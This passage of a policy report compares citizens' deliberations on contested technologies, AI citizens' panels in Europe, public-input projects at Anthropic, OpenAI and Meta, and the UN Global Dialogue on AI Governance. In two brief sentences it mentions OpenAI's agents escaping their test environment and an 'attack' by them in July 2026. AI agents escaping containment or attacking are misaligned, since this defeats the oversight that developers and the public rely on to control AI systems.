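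The commission invited 500 randomly selected citizens, and 478 attended an orientation on 16 September. Twelve days later they received a 70-page sourcebook, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. The commission wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power in general, and each side of the dispute wrote a chapter making its case. The participants met for a final session from 13 to 15 October, and all but seven of the 478 voted at the end.

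Of the 471 who voted, 59.5% wanted construction to resume and 40.5% wanted it to stop for good, a gap far larger than the margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The commission had surveyed participants four times, and its chairman said they became steadily more convinced that work should resume. Many of those who changed their views were in their 20s and 30s (Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

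Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his pledge to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. The government then let citizens watch the construction, which a monitoring group of local residents has done since 2018, according to The Asia Business Daily.

In the panel's final survey, 53.2% of participants wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted it to rely more. Many must therefore have wanted to finish these two reactors but build fewer in future. A vote on nuclear power in general would not have shown this.

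### When the advice decided the outcome

| | Who decided | Was the decision still open? | How participants were chosen | Promise to respond | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | The scientists present, then the NIH | Yes, scientists had paused the experiments | Invitation, with Berg making the final choice | No formal promise, but the NIH was the main funder | The NIH adopted the statement the next day |
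| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council | Yes, under a moratorium | The city manager picked residents | No formal promise, but the council had asked for the advice | An ordinance, passed 9–0 |
| GM Nation?, 2003 | British government | Officially yes, but many participants doubted it | Open meetings and forms, plus ten recruited groups | To consider the responses | Conditional approval of one maize, which its maker abandoned |
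| Shin-Kori, 2017 | South Korean government | Yes, construction had stopped | Random selection | To respect the recommendation | Construction resumed |

In Cambridge and South Korea, work stopped while the panel deliberated, so the authorities needed an answer before work could restart. Each panel's question was also narrow enough to answer yes or no, and the authority that received the answer could act on it without other bodies. GM Nation? covered a whole technology and produced a general mood, which ministers could reconcile with several different decisions.

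Sullivan picked his board by hand, so random selection does not explain the difference. But hand-picking works only when residents trust the person choosing, and Park and Thacher warn that other cities could not count on that trust. The Cambridge council acted without a formal promise, so that does not explain the difference either. A promise probably mattered more in South Korea, where the panel's answer went against the president's own pledge. The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show which condition was essential.

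A worldwide panel on AI would have neither a single authority to report to nor any guarantee that developers would wait for its advice.

### What would have happened anyway

GM Nation? probably had the least effect. Weeks before the debate's report appeared, the prime minister's strategy unit had concluded that existing GM crops had little commercial potential in Britain, according to press comment reproduced in GMWatch's *Threat of civil unrest over GM*. Ministers were also waiting for the results of field trials. They already had reasons to go slowly, and a manufacturer could have given up on a poor market without any public debate.

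The research in Cambridge would probably have gone ahead without the board. The NIH had issued its guidelines by then, and a councillor, Barbara Ackerman, doubted that a ban would work. If scientists couldn't use their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The moratorium had little effect on Harvard, because its new laboratories would not be ready until about June 1977, although MIT had some ready in December.

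A local ban was still possible. Mayor Alfred Vellucci pressed for one until the final meeting, and the council had split 5–4 over a mere pause. Park and Thacher write that a ban nearly passed, but the 6–5 vote they report cannot be right, because the council had nine members. The board most likely made it easier for councillors to reject a ban, and the extra safety rules certainly came from it.

Biogen and other companies stayed in Cambridge after the council extended those rules to private firms. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the biosafety ordinance, then the strictest in the country, helped to keep the industry there. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* plausibly attributes this to the rules' clarity, which reassured lenders and property developers. Harvard and MIT would surely have attracted biotechnology firms anyway, but the history suggests that strict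 local rules need not drive an industry away.

South Korea offers the best evidence that a deliberation changed the outcome. Without the panel, Moon would have had to cancel two partly built reactors or break his pledge on his own authority. He committed himself to the result before anyone knew it, and a vote against the reactors would have been just as hard to ignore, though he may have wanted a way out of an expensive promise and expected the panel to provide one.

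The panel had less influence on later energy policy. A majority of its members had wanted less nuclear power, but in a 2026 poll 90% of South Koreans called it necessary and 70% wanted new plants to go ahead as planned (The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*). The government was expected to proceed with two more plants.

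## What citizens' panels on AI have concluded and what followed

The panels in Cambridge and South Korea reported to authorities that had stopped work and needed an answer. Panels on AI have had much less to decide. Their organisers, mostly universities and non-profits but also one foreign ministry, have asked small groups what they think of AI in general and received broad advice about jobs, education and deepfakes. Few governments, if any, appear to have done anything differently as a result.

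### Early panels in Britain and Belgium

Panels that met before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, because their members judged weaker AI systems than today's. In Greater Manchester, organisers recruited nine residents at roadshows that began in July 2022 and gave them two days of training. According to Manchester Metropolitan University, businesses and researchers then pitched products or ideas to the residents over four sessions and faced intensive questioning. The residents had no power over the products, but they spoke directly to the people who did.

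The People's Panel on AI had 11 members and met in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), the organisers were pleased to find one outside mention of the panel, in a write-up of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to report others. Three months later, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) listed Connected by Data's own policy brief and a video of two panel members speaking at an industry conference on digital ethics, which were useful publicity but not a reply from the government.

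Belgium's panel was larger, and the foreign ministry commissioned it for the country's 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU. Sixty Belgians, chosen by lottery, met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. The ministry asked them how they viewed AI's further development in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers wanted a "vision" rather than a list of recommendations, partly because they expected technical advice to go out of date quickly.

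*A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, sets out nine messages from a citizens' panel. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they wanted people involved throughout high-risk decisions such as medical diagnoses and loans, not just at the end. They objected that the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, treated deepfakes as low risk. They preferred several European AI companies to a single champion, suggested taxing profits from the use of AI and called a universal basic income a valid option. They admitted that their view on economics was not fully developed and asked for a separate panel on it.

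Average trust in AI among the members rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the process. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the members warned in their own text of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the organisers were concerned about how critical members were in the early sessions and changed the choice of speakers for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion. This is a reason to be wary of both figures, and the rise in trust may owe as much to the speakers as to the deliberation.

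Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution appears to involve the public without seriously considering its views. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but trade unions and digital-rights groups were missing. The organisers' list of suggested books and films included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. The questions assumed that AI would keep developing, so members had little room to ask whether it should.

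These criticisms of the process are convincing, but Petit and Oleart also argue, less convincingly, that the panel mostly built support for policies that suit big technology companies. Members wanted more investment in European AI, but they also wanted measures that no technology company would have asked for: action against monopolies, stricter treatment of deepfakes than the EU had just agreed, and financial penalties for uses of AI that fail an assessment of their environmental cost and social value.

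The panel's objection to the AI Act came too late, because negotiators had settled the law in December 2023, two months before the first session. Members presented their messages in May 2024. In a speech in reply, published on the Czech website Kurzy.cz, a speaker apparently representing the European Commission praised the "9 clear messages" and took note of the members' wish to contribute. FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian ministry, said the panel's vision would inspire the Commission and the Belgian government and inform their policies. In these statements, neither the speaker nor the ministry accepted or rejected a particular proposal. The organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, so the wider public heard little about the panel.

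### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The best-documented recent case is an assembly that the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The centre and a private foundation paid for it, and no public authority commissioned it. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, the participants' task was to reflect on their attitudes towards AI.

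The organisers began by sending a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen residents, and 734 replied. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 77% about deepfakes and 59% about job losses. Some 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% didn't know. Only 7% chose international organisations, which is discouraging for anyone planning a global process. The percentages are rough because only about one in ten people replied, and the organisers suspect that the subject put off those who felt they knew little about it.

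The organisers selected 40 people from the 177 respondents who were willing and available. The group met for four days over two weekends. On the first day, they heard an introduction to AI from an EPFL professor and talked to two members of the Swiss parliament. On the second, they heard from more experts and had sorted their concerns into eight groups by the end of the day. They reduced these to five on the third day. On the fourth, they wrote and voted on proposals, some for politicians and others for society at large.

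The organisers count 20 proposals, although the English version of the report lists 19. Participants wanted a national AI strategy and a new federal office to carry it out. They would tax or charge AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and adapt unemployment insurance to help people change careers. An independent body would audit whether AI tools meet ethical standards, and a task force of officials, police and outside experts would fight cybercrime. Authors would be able to refuse to let AI use their work. One proposal was to give more public money to sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting in person.

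Participants also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of who should receive it. They may well have reached this view independently, since the survey had already found high trust in universities. But EPFL hosted the assembly and helped pay for it, and an EPFL professor gave the introductory talk. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel pushed, but the choice of speakers could still have influenced them. The proposal would have been more persuasive if the host had no stake in research funding.

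Participants also left with a more favourable view of AI, as the Belgians had. In contrast, the official report on Britain's GM debate found that people became more sceptical as they learned more. Learning about a technology evidently does not always move opinion in the same direction. AI is also easier to like after a demonstration, and the Belgian members had seen 15 on their first day.

The final report, published in February 2026, describes the proposals as a "working basis" for academic and political discussion and says the organisers will look for ways to bring them into future debates. It records no official reply, and no authority was obliged to give one because none had asked for the advice.

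### Edinburgh and Ireland

The 99 stakeholders at the University of Edinburgh's event in March 2026 came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Governments can learn from them what a cross-section of interested people would accept, but not what the Scottish public as a whole thinks.

Their recommendations are narrower than the Belgian and Swiss ones, and a government could act on several directly. The University of Edinburgh reports that participants wanted a law allowing companies to use Scottish health service data only where the public benefits. They also wanted developers of new commercial data centres in Scotland to set up a trust that benefits the local community. They asked the British government to clarify who is legally responsible when AI contributes to a harmful medical decision, and to commit long-term funding to the national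 supercomputer. The university hosts that supercomputer, so here too the organiser would benefit from a recommendation made at its own event.

The report on the event also calls for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended a similar assembly in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations described in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee repeated the call in its second report the following June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Irish assembly would be more likely to influence policy than any of the panels so far, because Ireland has already held referendums on what its assemblies recommended.

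### What they agreed on and what they left out

Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) notes that many of the Belgian panel's messages resemble those of the British People's Panel. The Belgian, Swiss and Edinburgh results also overlap considerably.

| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Edinburgh, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and skills | Retrain workers, perhaps with money from a "robot tax" | Charge providers that cause lasting job losses and support career changes | Invest in data and AI skills |
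| Human control | Keep people involved throughout high-risk decisions | Limit AI's power to make decisions on its own | Settle who is responsible for medical decisions that involve AI |
| Creative work | Label works made with AI and pay the original artists | Label works made by humans and let authors refuse AI use | Not among the main recommendations |
| Public money | Invest more in European AI | Fund Swiss AI research for the long term | Fund computing infrastructure for the long term |
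| Who should act | The EU, which should also lead on global agreements | Mainly Swiss authorities | The Scottish and British governments |

All three groups wanted AI to go ahead with stronger public control and more public money. They disagreed mainly on who should act, and each tended to choose the government closest to its organisers. All of them met in western Europe, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people in Lagos or Jakarta would conclude.

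The 60-member Belgian panel was the only one to make global agreements a main theme. Its members pointed to existing agreements on nuclear weapons, climate and landmines, and liked the landmine model, in which willing countries sign first and others join later. But they also worried that such agreements could slow European AI and give rival powers an advantage, so they asked the EU to keep up a rapid pace while it negotiated. Governments face the same dilemma, which neither they nor the panel have resolved.

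None of the groups made a main recommendation about loss of control or superintelligence, which worry many of the people calling for a global conversation. The Belgian panel wanted global agreements to cover ethics, including the use of AI in war, along with climate impact and social justice, though one member wrote a poem comparing AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The closest the Swiss participants came to either topic was a wish to limit AI's autonomous decision-making, which appears in the introduction to their report but not in its formal proposals.

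In the Swiss survey, 63% were nevertheless very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were concerned about job losses. When respondents could name up to two political priorities, about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, an estimate based on its share of all answers. Polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals, as Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. A panel could have worked out what the concerned majority wanted done.

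The way the organisers set the task probably explains much of the gap. The Belgian organisers asked about the next five years. The Swiss participants chose their own issues but then had to write practical proposals, which favours measures a national government can take. Neither group of organisers asked whether companies should build AI that outperforms people, or how fast they should go. Both panels also met before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. The panels therefore offer almost no guidance on whether the public would support slowing AI down.

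### Written consultations in three countries

Governments have also asked for written comments on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations. Australia's, on responsible AI, received 510 submissions in 2023. In early 2024, an American one on AI models that anyone can download and modify received 326, and a Colombian one on a national plan for AI received 73.

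To find out whether each government had used what it heard, Aaronson and Moreno read official speeches and final documents and wrote to the Colombian ministry. They then placed each government on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. They found that all three informed people, asked for their views and acknowledged the answers, but they considered none of them responsive, meaning that none really changed its policies because of the comments.

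Colombia's consultation is the clearest failure. The ministry gave people just over a week to comment on a draft that was hard to find, and published the final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry maintains that public comments improved the plan, but Aaronson and Moreno found that it had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked as coming from the public. The American agency asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions. An official later said the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were.

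Australia did much better. It allowed two months for submissions and held roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Its interim response, published in January 2024, answered points from named submissions and linked a new temporary expert advisory group to requests for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still rate Australia no higher than the other two, which seems harsh, since the advisory group is a documented result, though a modest one.

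Aaronson and Moreno's method can only detect influence that leaves a written trace. A ministry might adopt an idea without crediting anyone, or thank the public for something it had already planned. They also criticise the turnout, which was below 1% of the population in every country, but the Belgian panel's was too. The makeup of the respondents is a more serious problem than their number. In Colombia, 57.5% of them worked in academia. Most American comments came from individuals, but Aaronson and Moreno describe the respondents as insiders rather than the broad public.

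The effect of a written consultation is easier to check than that of a panel. Consultations usually concern a document that a ministry is about to finish, so anyone can compare the draft with the final version and see whether the comments changed it. The Belgian and Swiss participants discussed AI in general, and no official had to accept or reject any particular sentence they wrote. If a panel worked on a draft policy, outsiders could check its effect in the same way, and its participants would still be informed and more representative than those who answer consultations.

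### From recommendation to policy

Every panel described here made recommendations or something close to them, but fewer received official replies. The Belgian members received thanks and a promise that their work would serve as inspiration. More followed from the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, a related topic. Its 150 members made 23 recommendations in April, and the Commission published its own strategy on the subject in July. But Petit and Oleart found that the Commission mostly kept the panel's work separate in the strategy, using it on specific points or to support arguments it was already making. Counting citations would therefore overestimate the panel's influence.

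Policy changes are rarer still. In their accounts of the British, Belgian and Swiss panels, the organisers do not report any resulting law or policy change, though they would have good reason to mention one. The Australian advisory group comes closest, but it followed a written consultation and operated only until September 2024. The Swiss and Edinburgh recommendations are recent, and governments may still adopt some of them.

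In summer 2026, Connected by Data and its partners launched the PAVE Case Book in Geneva. It collects more than 80 case studies of public participation in AI. The organisations hope that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This would link local discussions to an international body, a connection that none of the panels above had. Soon after the launch, the plan had no dedicated budget.

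## What AI companies did with public input

A company that asks the public about its own chatbot can act on the answers without anyone else's consent, while governments often need a new law to change policy and were free to ignore the panels in Belgium and Switzerland. Since 2023 Anthropic has trained an experimental model on rules that members of the public proposed, and OpenAI has announced changes to its rulebook after a survey. Both efforts concerned how a chatbot should answer people, a much narrower subject than advocates of a global conversation had in mind.

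### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. During training, a second AI model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns to prefer such answers. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles used in 2023, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges the "outsized role" this gave them. To find out what other people would choose, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that promotes public input into AI.

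A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Huang, Liao and colleagues kept only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because others had submitted confused statements in a pilot (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). This made the results tidier but excluded the people who knew least about AI, even though it will affect them too.

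Participants visited a website with the prompt "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and 21 example statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. Altogether they proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, without discussing the statements with one another. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that this kind of training could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which left 275 statements.

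Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the team multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other that agreed. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The team chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. "AI should not give advice" failed because few people supported it. Two opposing statements, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty, failed because the groups disagreed about them.

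*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it was a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the formula protected the smaller of the two groups, though not minorities too small or scattered to form their own group. In the raw data, one group had 708 members and the other 386. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have had about 76% support overall, but it would have scored only 0.38 and failed.

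Next, the team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the finished document overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions and compared them.

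| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response. Only the difference in harmlessness scores is statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues describe it as "only just" so. They label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to be sure which model did better.

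The public model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes this difference as clear but small. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public model declined political questions more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American opinion, for both conservatives and liberals.

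None of these tests measured whether the models followed their constitutions. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Anthropic also thinks training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

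The experiment is dated because its models were small even by 2023 standards, but it showed that a company can turn votes into training instructions without making a model noticeably less capable. Neither Anthropic's account nor the paper reports that any product used the public constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its rulebook

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, the company published a fuller account of such a study, *Collective alignment*. The study's roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

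OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible answers to each. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings, without discussing them with anyone else. Participants did not comment on the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

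The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI points out that the AI model had previously learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI looked for possible rule changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read participants' responses and proposed changes. In the other, an AI model searched for patterns of disagreement and tested which new wording would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher realised from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but it could handle many more responses.

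OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside. One adopted change concerned political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* reports that OpenAI did not adopt preferences for tailored political content or for erotica for adults.

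OpenAI reasonably worried that a permissive rule could allow manipulation on a mass scale. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so a person ranking four answers about an election could not see what would happen if a campaign requested a million of them. But OpenAI did not raise this problem with the participants, who might have changed their minds, or check the final proposals with them. It could have done both in a discussion with them.

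OpenAI's survey is still the best-documented case of public input changing a company's rules. The company published its data and admitted that some proposals failed. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Model Spec's higher-ranking rules, so the public had the most influence over the lowest-stakes rules.

### Forums where participants talked to one another

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a deliberative Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. More than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Democracy Technologies reports that they attended two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give advice and the other on how chatbots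 should interact with people. Researchers at Stanford, rather than Meta, examined the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

Another forum, in October 2024, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, one question was how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences". That wording presupposes that people want such agents, much as the Belgian panel's questions presupposed that AI would keep developing. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* identifies a recurring theme in the forums: people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed.

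Meta said that the 2023 forum would complement advice from experts and other interested groups. This makes the forum's influence hard to trace, because a policy team can consider the public's view alongside others without saying which prevailed. OpenAI's approach was weaker as deliberation but easier to check, because OpenAI started with a written rule and asked whether to change it.

Stanford later brought several companies together in its Industry-Wide Forum. The first members were Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* announced two more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six. In November 2025 the forum gathered the views of 503 people in India and the United States. Its guiding questions, listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were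 how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The second question is close to market research. Stanford convened the discussion, but the lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says it would cover questions the AI industry was already considering.

One advantage of a joint forum over a single company's is that when several competitors hear the same answer, each can adopt a costly safeguard with less fear that the others will undercut it. This would work only if the six companies committed to acting together.

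### Larger surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, in which it chooses questions and puts them to people around the world every other month. Participants explain their answers through an AI-based interface. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It calls the process deliberation, but "survey" seems more accurate, and the organisation has itself described one round as a survey of 1,000 people. A round on how much people trust AI agents accompanied the Industry-Wide Forum.

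The organisation wants the answers to affect AI models directly. Agnew, its research director, describes turning the answers into tests of how well a language model predicts what people in a particular country or group think. A developer could use such a test to find out whose opinions its model gets wrong. OpenAI hosted an event for a competition based on the Global Dialogues data, but this did not commit the company to anything.

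Anthropic published two much larger studies in 2026. For the first, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users individually, in 70 languages, in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common hope, held by 18.8%, was to do better and more meaningful work. Unreliable answers came up as a concern in 26.7% of interviews, jobs and the economy in 22.3%, and existential risk, such as AI that nobody can control, in 6.7%. The interviewees already found Claude useful enough to keep using, so these percentages do not describe the public. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. The next steps it names are mostly further research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing.

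The second study did reach people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Of the respondents, 64% worried about job losses and 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used.

### Behaviour, but not pace

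Critics can fairly object that companies ask the public how a chatbot should behave, but not whether or how fast to build more powerful systems. Huang and colleagues similarly note that their own work did not cover public input into a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

| | Who chose the question | Did participants discuss it? | What the company did with the answers |
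|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No | Trained an experimental model |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | No | Announced some changes to the Model Spec |
| Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | Yes | Treated them as one source of advice |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Stanford and the companies | Yes | Received feedback on AI agents |
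| Global Dialogues | Collective Intelligence Project | Mostly individual answers | Varies, since no single company runs it |
| Claude user interviews, 2026 | Anthropic | No, an AI interviewed each person | Planned more research |
| Public Record survey, 2026 | Anthropic | No | Published them and plans to repeat the survey |

The format of the 2023 experiment ruled out questions about the pace of AI development. Every principle had to begin "Choose the response that...", so a principle could make a chatbot more polite but could not require Anthropic to delay its next model. OpenAI's participants could only rank answers that a chatbot might give. The question at the forums on agents was how people should use them, so a participant who wanted companies to stop building agents would have had to reject the question.

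The Public Record survey is a partial counterexample. It asked Americans to choose up to three steps that would best ensure AI develops in humanity's interest. Of the respondents, 27% chose slowing AI development for safety, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. The 27% doesn't measure total support for a slowdown, because respondents could favour one but rank other steps higher. It also can't be compared directly with the Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence, which asked a different question.

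Anthropic announced no change to its own pace of development when it published these results. It pointed to its recent policy proposals, which include mandatory safety tests and government power to block dangerous systems. The proposals fit what respondents wanted, but Anthropic did not claim that the survey had led to them. The survey predates the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which may have changed people's minds about how fast AI should be developed.

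The companies give reasons for consulting people about how AI models behave. OpenAI argues that a model's default settings are powerful and that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in these accounts why the same argument should not apply to how fast AI advances. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee whom the company thanks for helping with its survey, later said that democratic processes should decide the pace.

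The companies could offer a practical defence. A company can make its chatbot more cautious about medical advice on its own, but if it slows down alone, a less careful rival may overtake it. This is why Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate. It is a good reason not to promise that a survey will settle the pace of the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why companies don't consult the public on decisions they already make alone, such as when to release a particular model. Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* names that decision as one in which the public should have more say.

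Even if companies did ask, many people might not trust them to run the exercise. AI companies were the least trusted institutions in Anthropic's survey. The American federal government and international bodies were trusted only slightly more, at 20% each. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%, but they cannot order a company to slow down.

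## Finding a host when governments disagree

Unlike a company's survey, a worldwide deliberation on advanced AI needs a host that rival governments will at least tolerate. The United Nations is the obvious candidate. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the closest thing so far to an official global conversation on AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, called there for "a conversation that's global, inclusive, and grounded in evidence", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

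### The UN Global Dialogue

UN members promised a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in their 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, in a resolution titled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons so that AI supports development and narrows digital divides. The mandate gives it no power to make rules. A late draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), also limited the Dialogue to non-military AI.

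The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, prepared for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share.

The meeting opened with speeches and a preliminary report from the scientific panel. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* then schedules two hours for governments and one hour for a mixed group of speakers. Separate sessions covered AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. The United Nations suggested that each of these start with a panel discussion, followed by remarks from countries and organisations that had signed up in advance.

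Attendance figures for the Dialogue differ. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries in EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). A law journal's blog post, EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), also gives more than 4,200 and links to the UN's list of frequently asked questions. None of these sources explains the difference, but the higher figure may count everyone who registered, or include visitors to the AI for Good summit, which overlapped with the Dialogue in the same building.

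The first UN Global AI Dialogue was not a deliberation by ordinary citizens. Richardson (2026), who attended for an interfaith group, describes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* a closed meeting of delegates whom the organisers had vetted. They came to speak for governments, companies or causes, and a diplomat reading an agreed statement can't change her position during the discussion. The written submissions were only a consultation.

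The Dialogue meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a yearly event. However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports from a closed-door discussion that the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session. Some campaigners propose attaching a citizens' process to the Dialogue, but they can therefore rely only on the 2027 session.

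### Rights, development and safety

The national statements differ on human rights. The EU called its approach "grounded in international human rights law" (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)), and Australia and Uruguay used similar language. The statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! concludes that countries are divided over the need for a rights-based approach.

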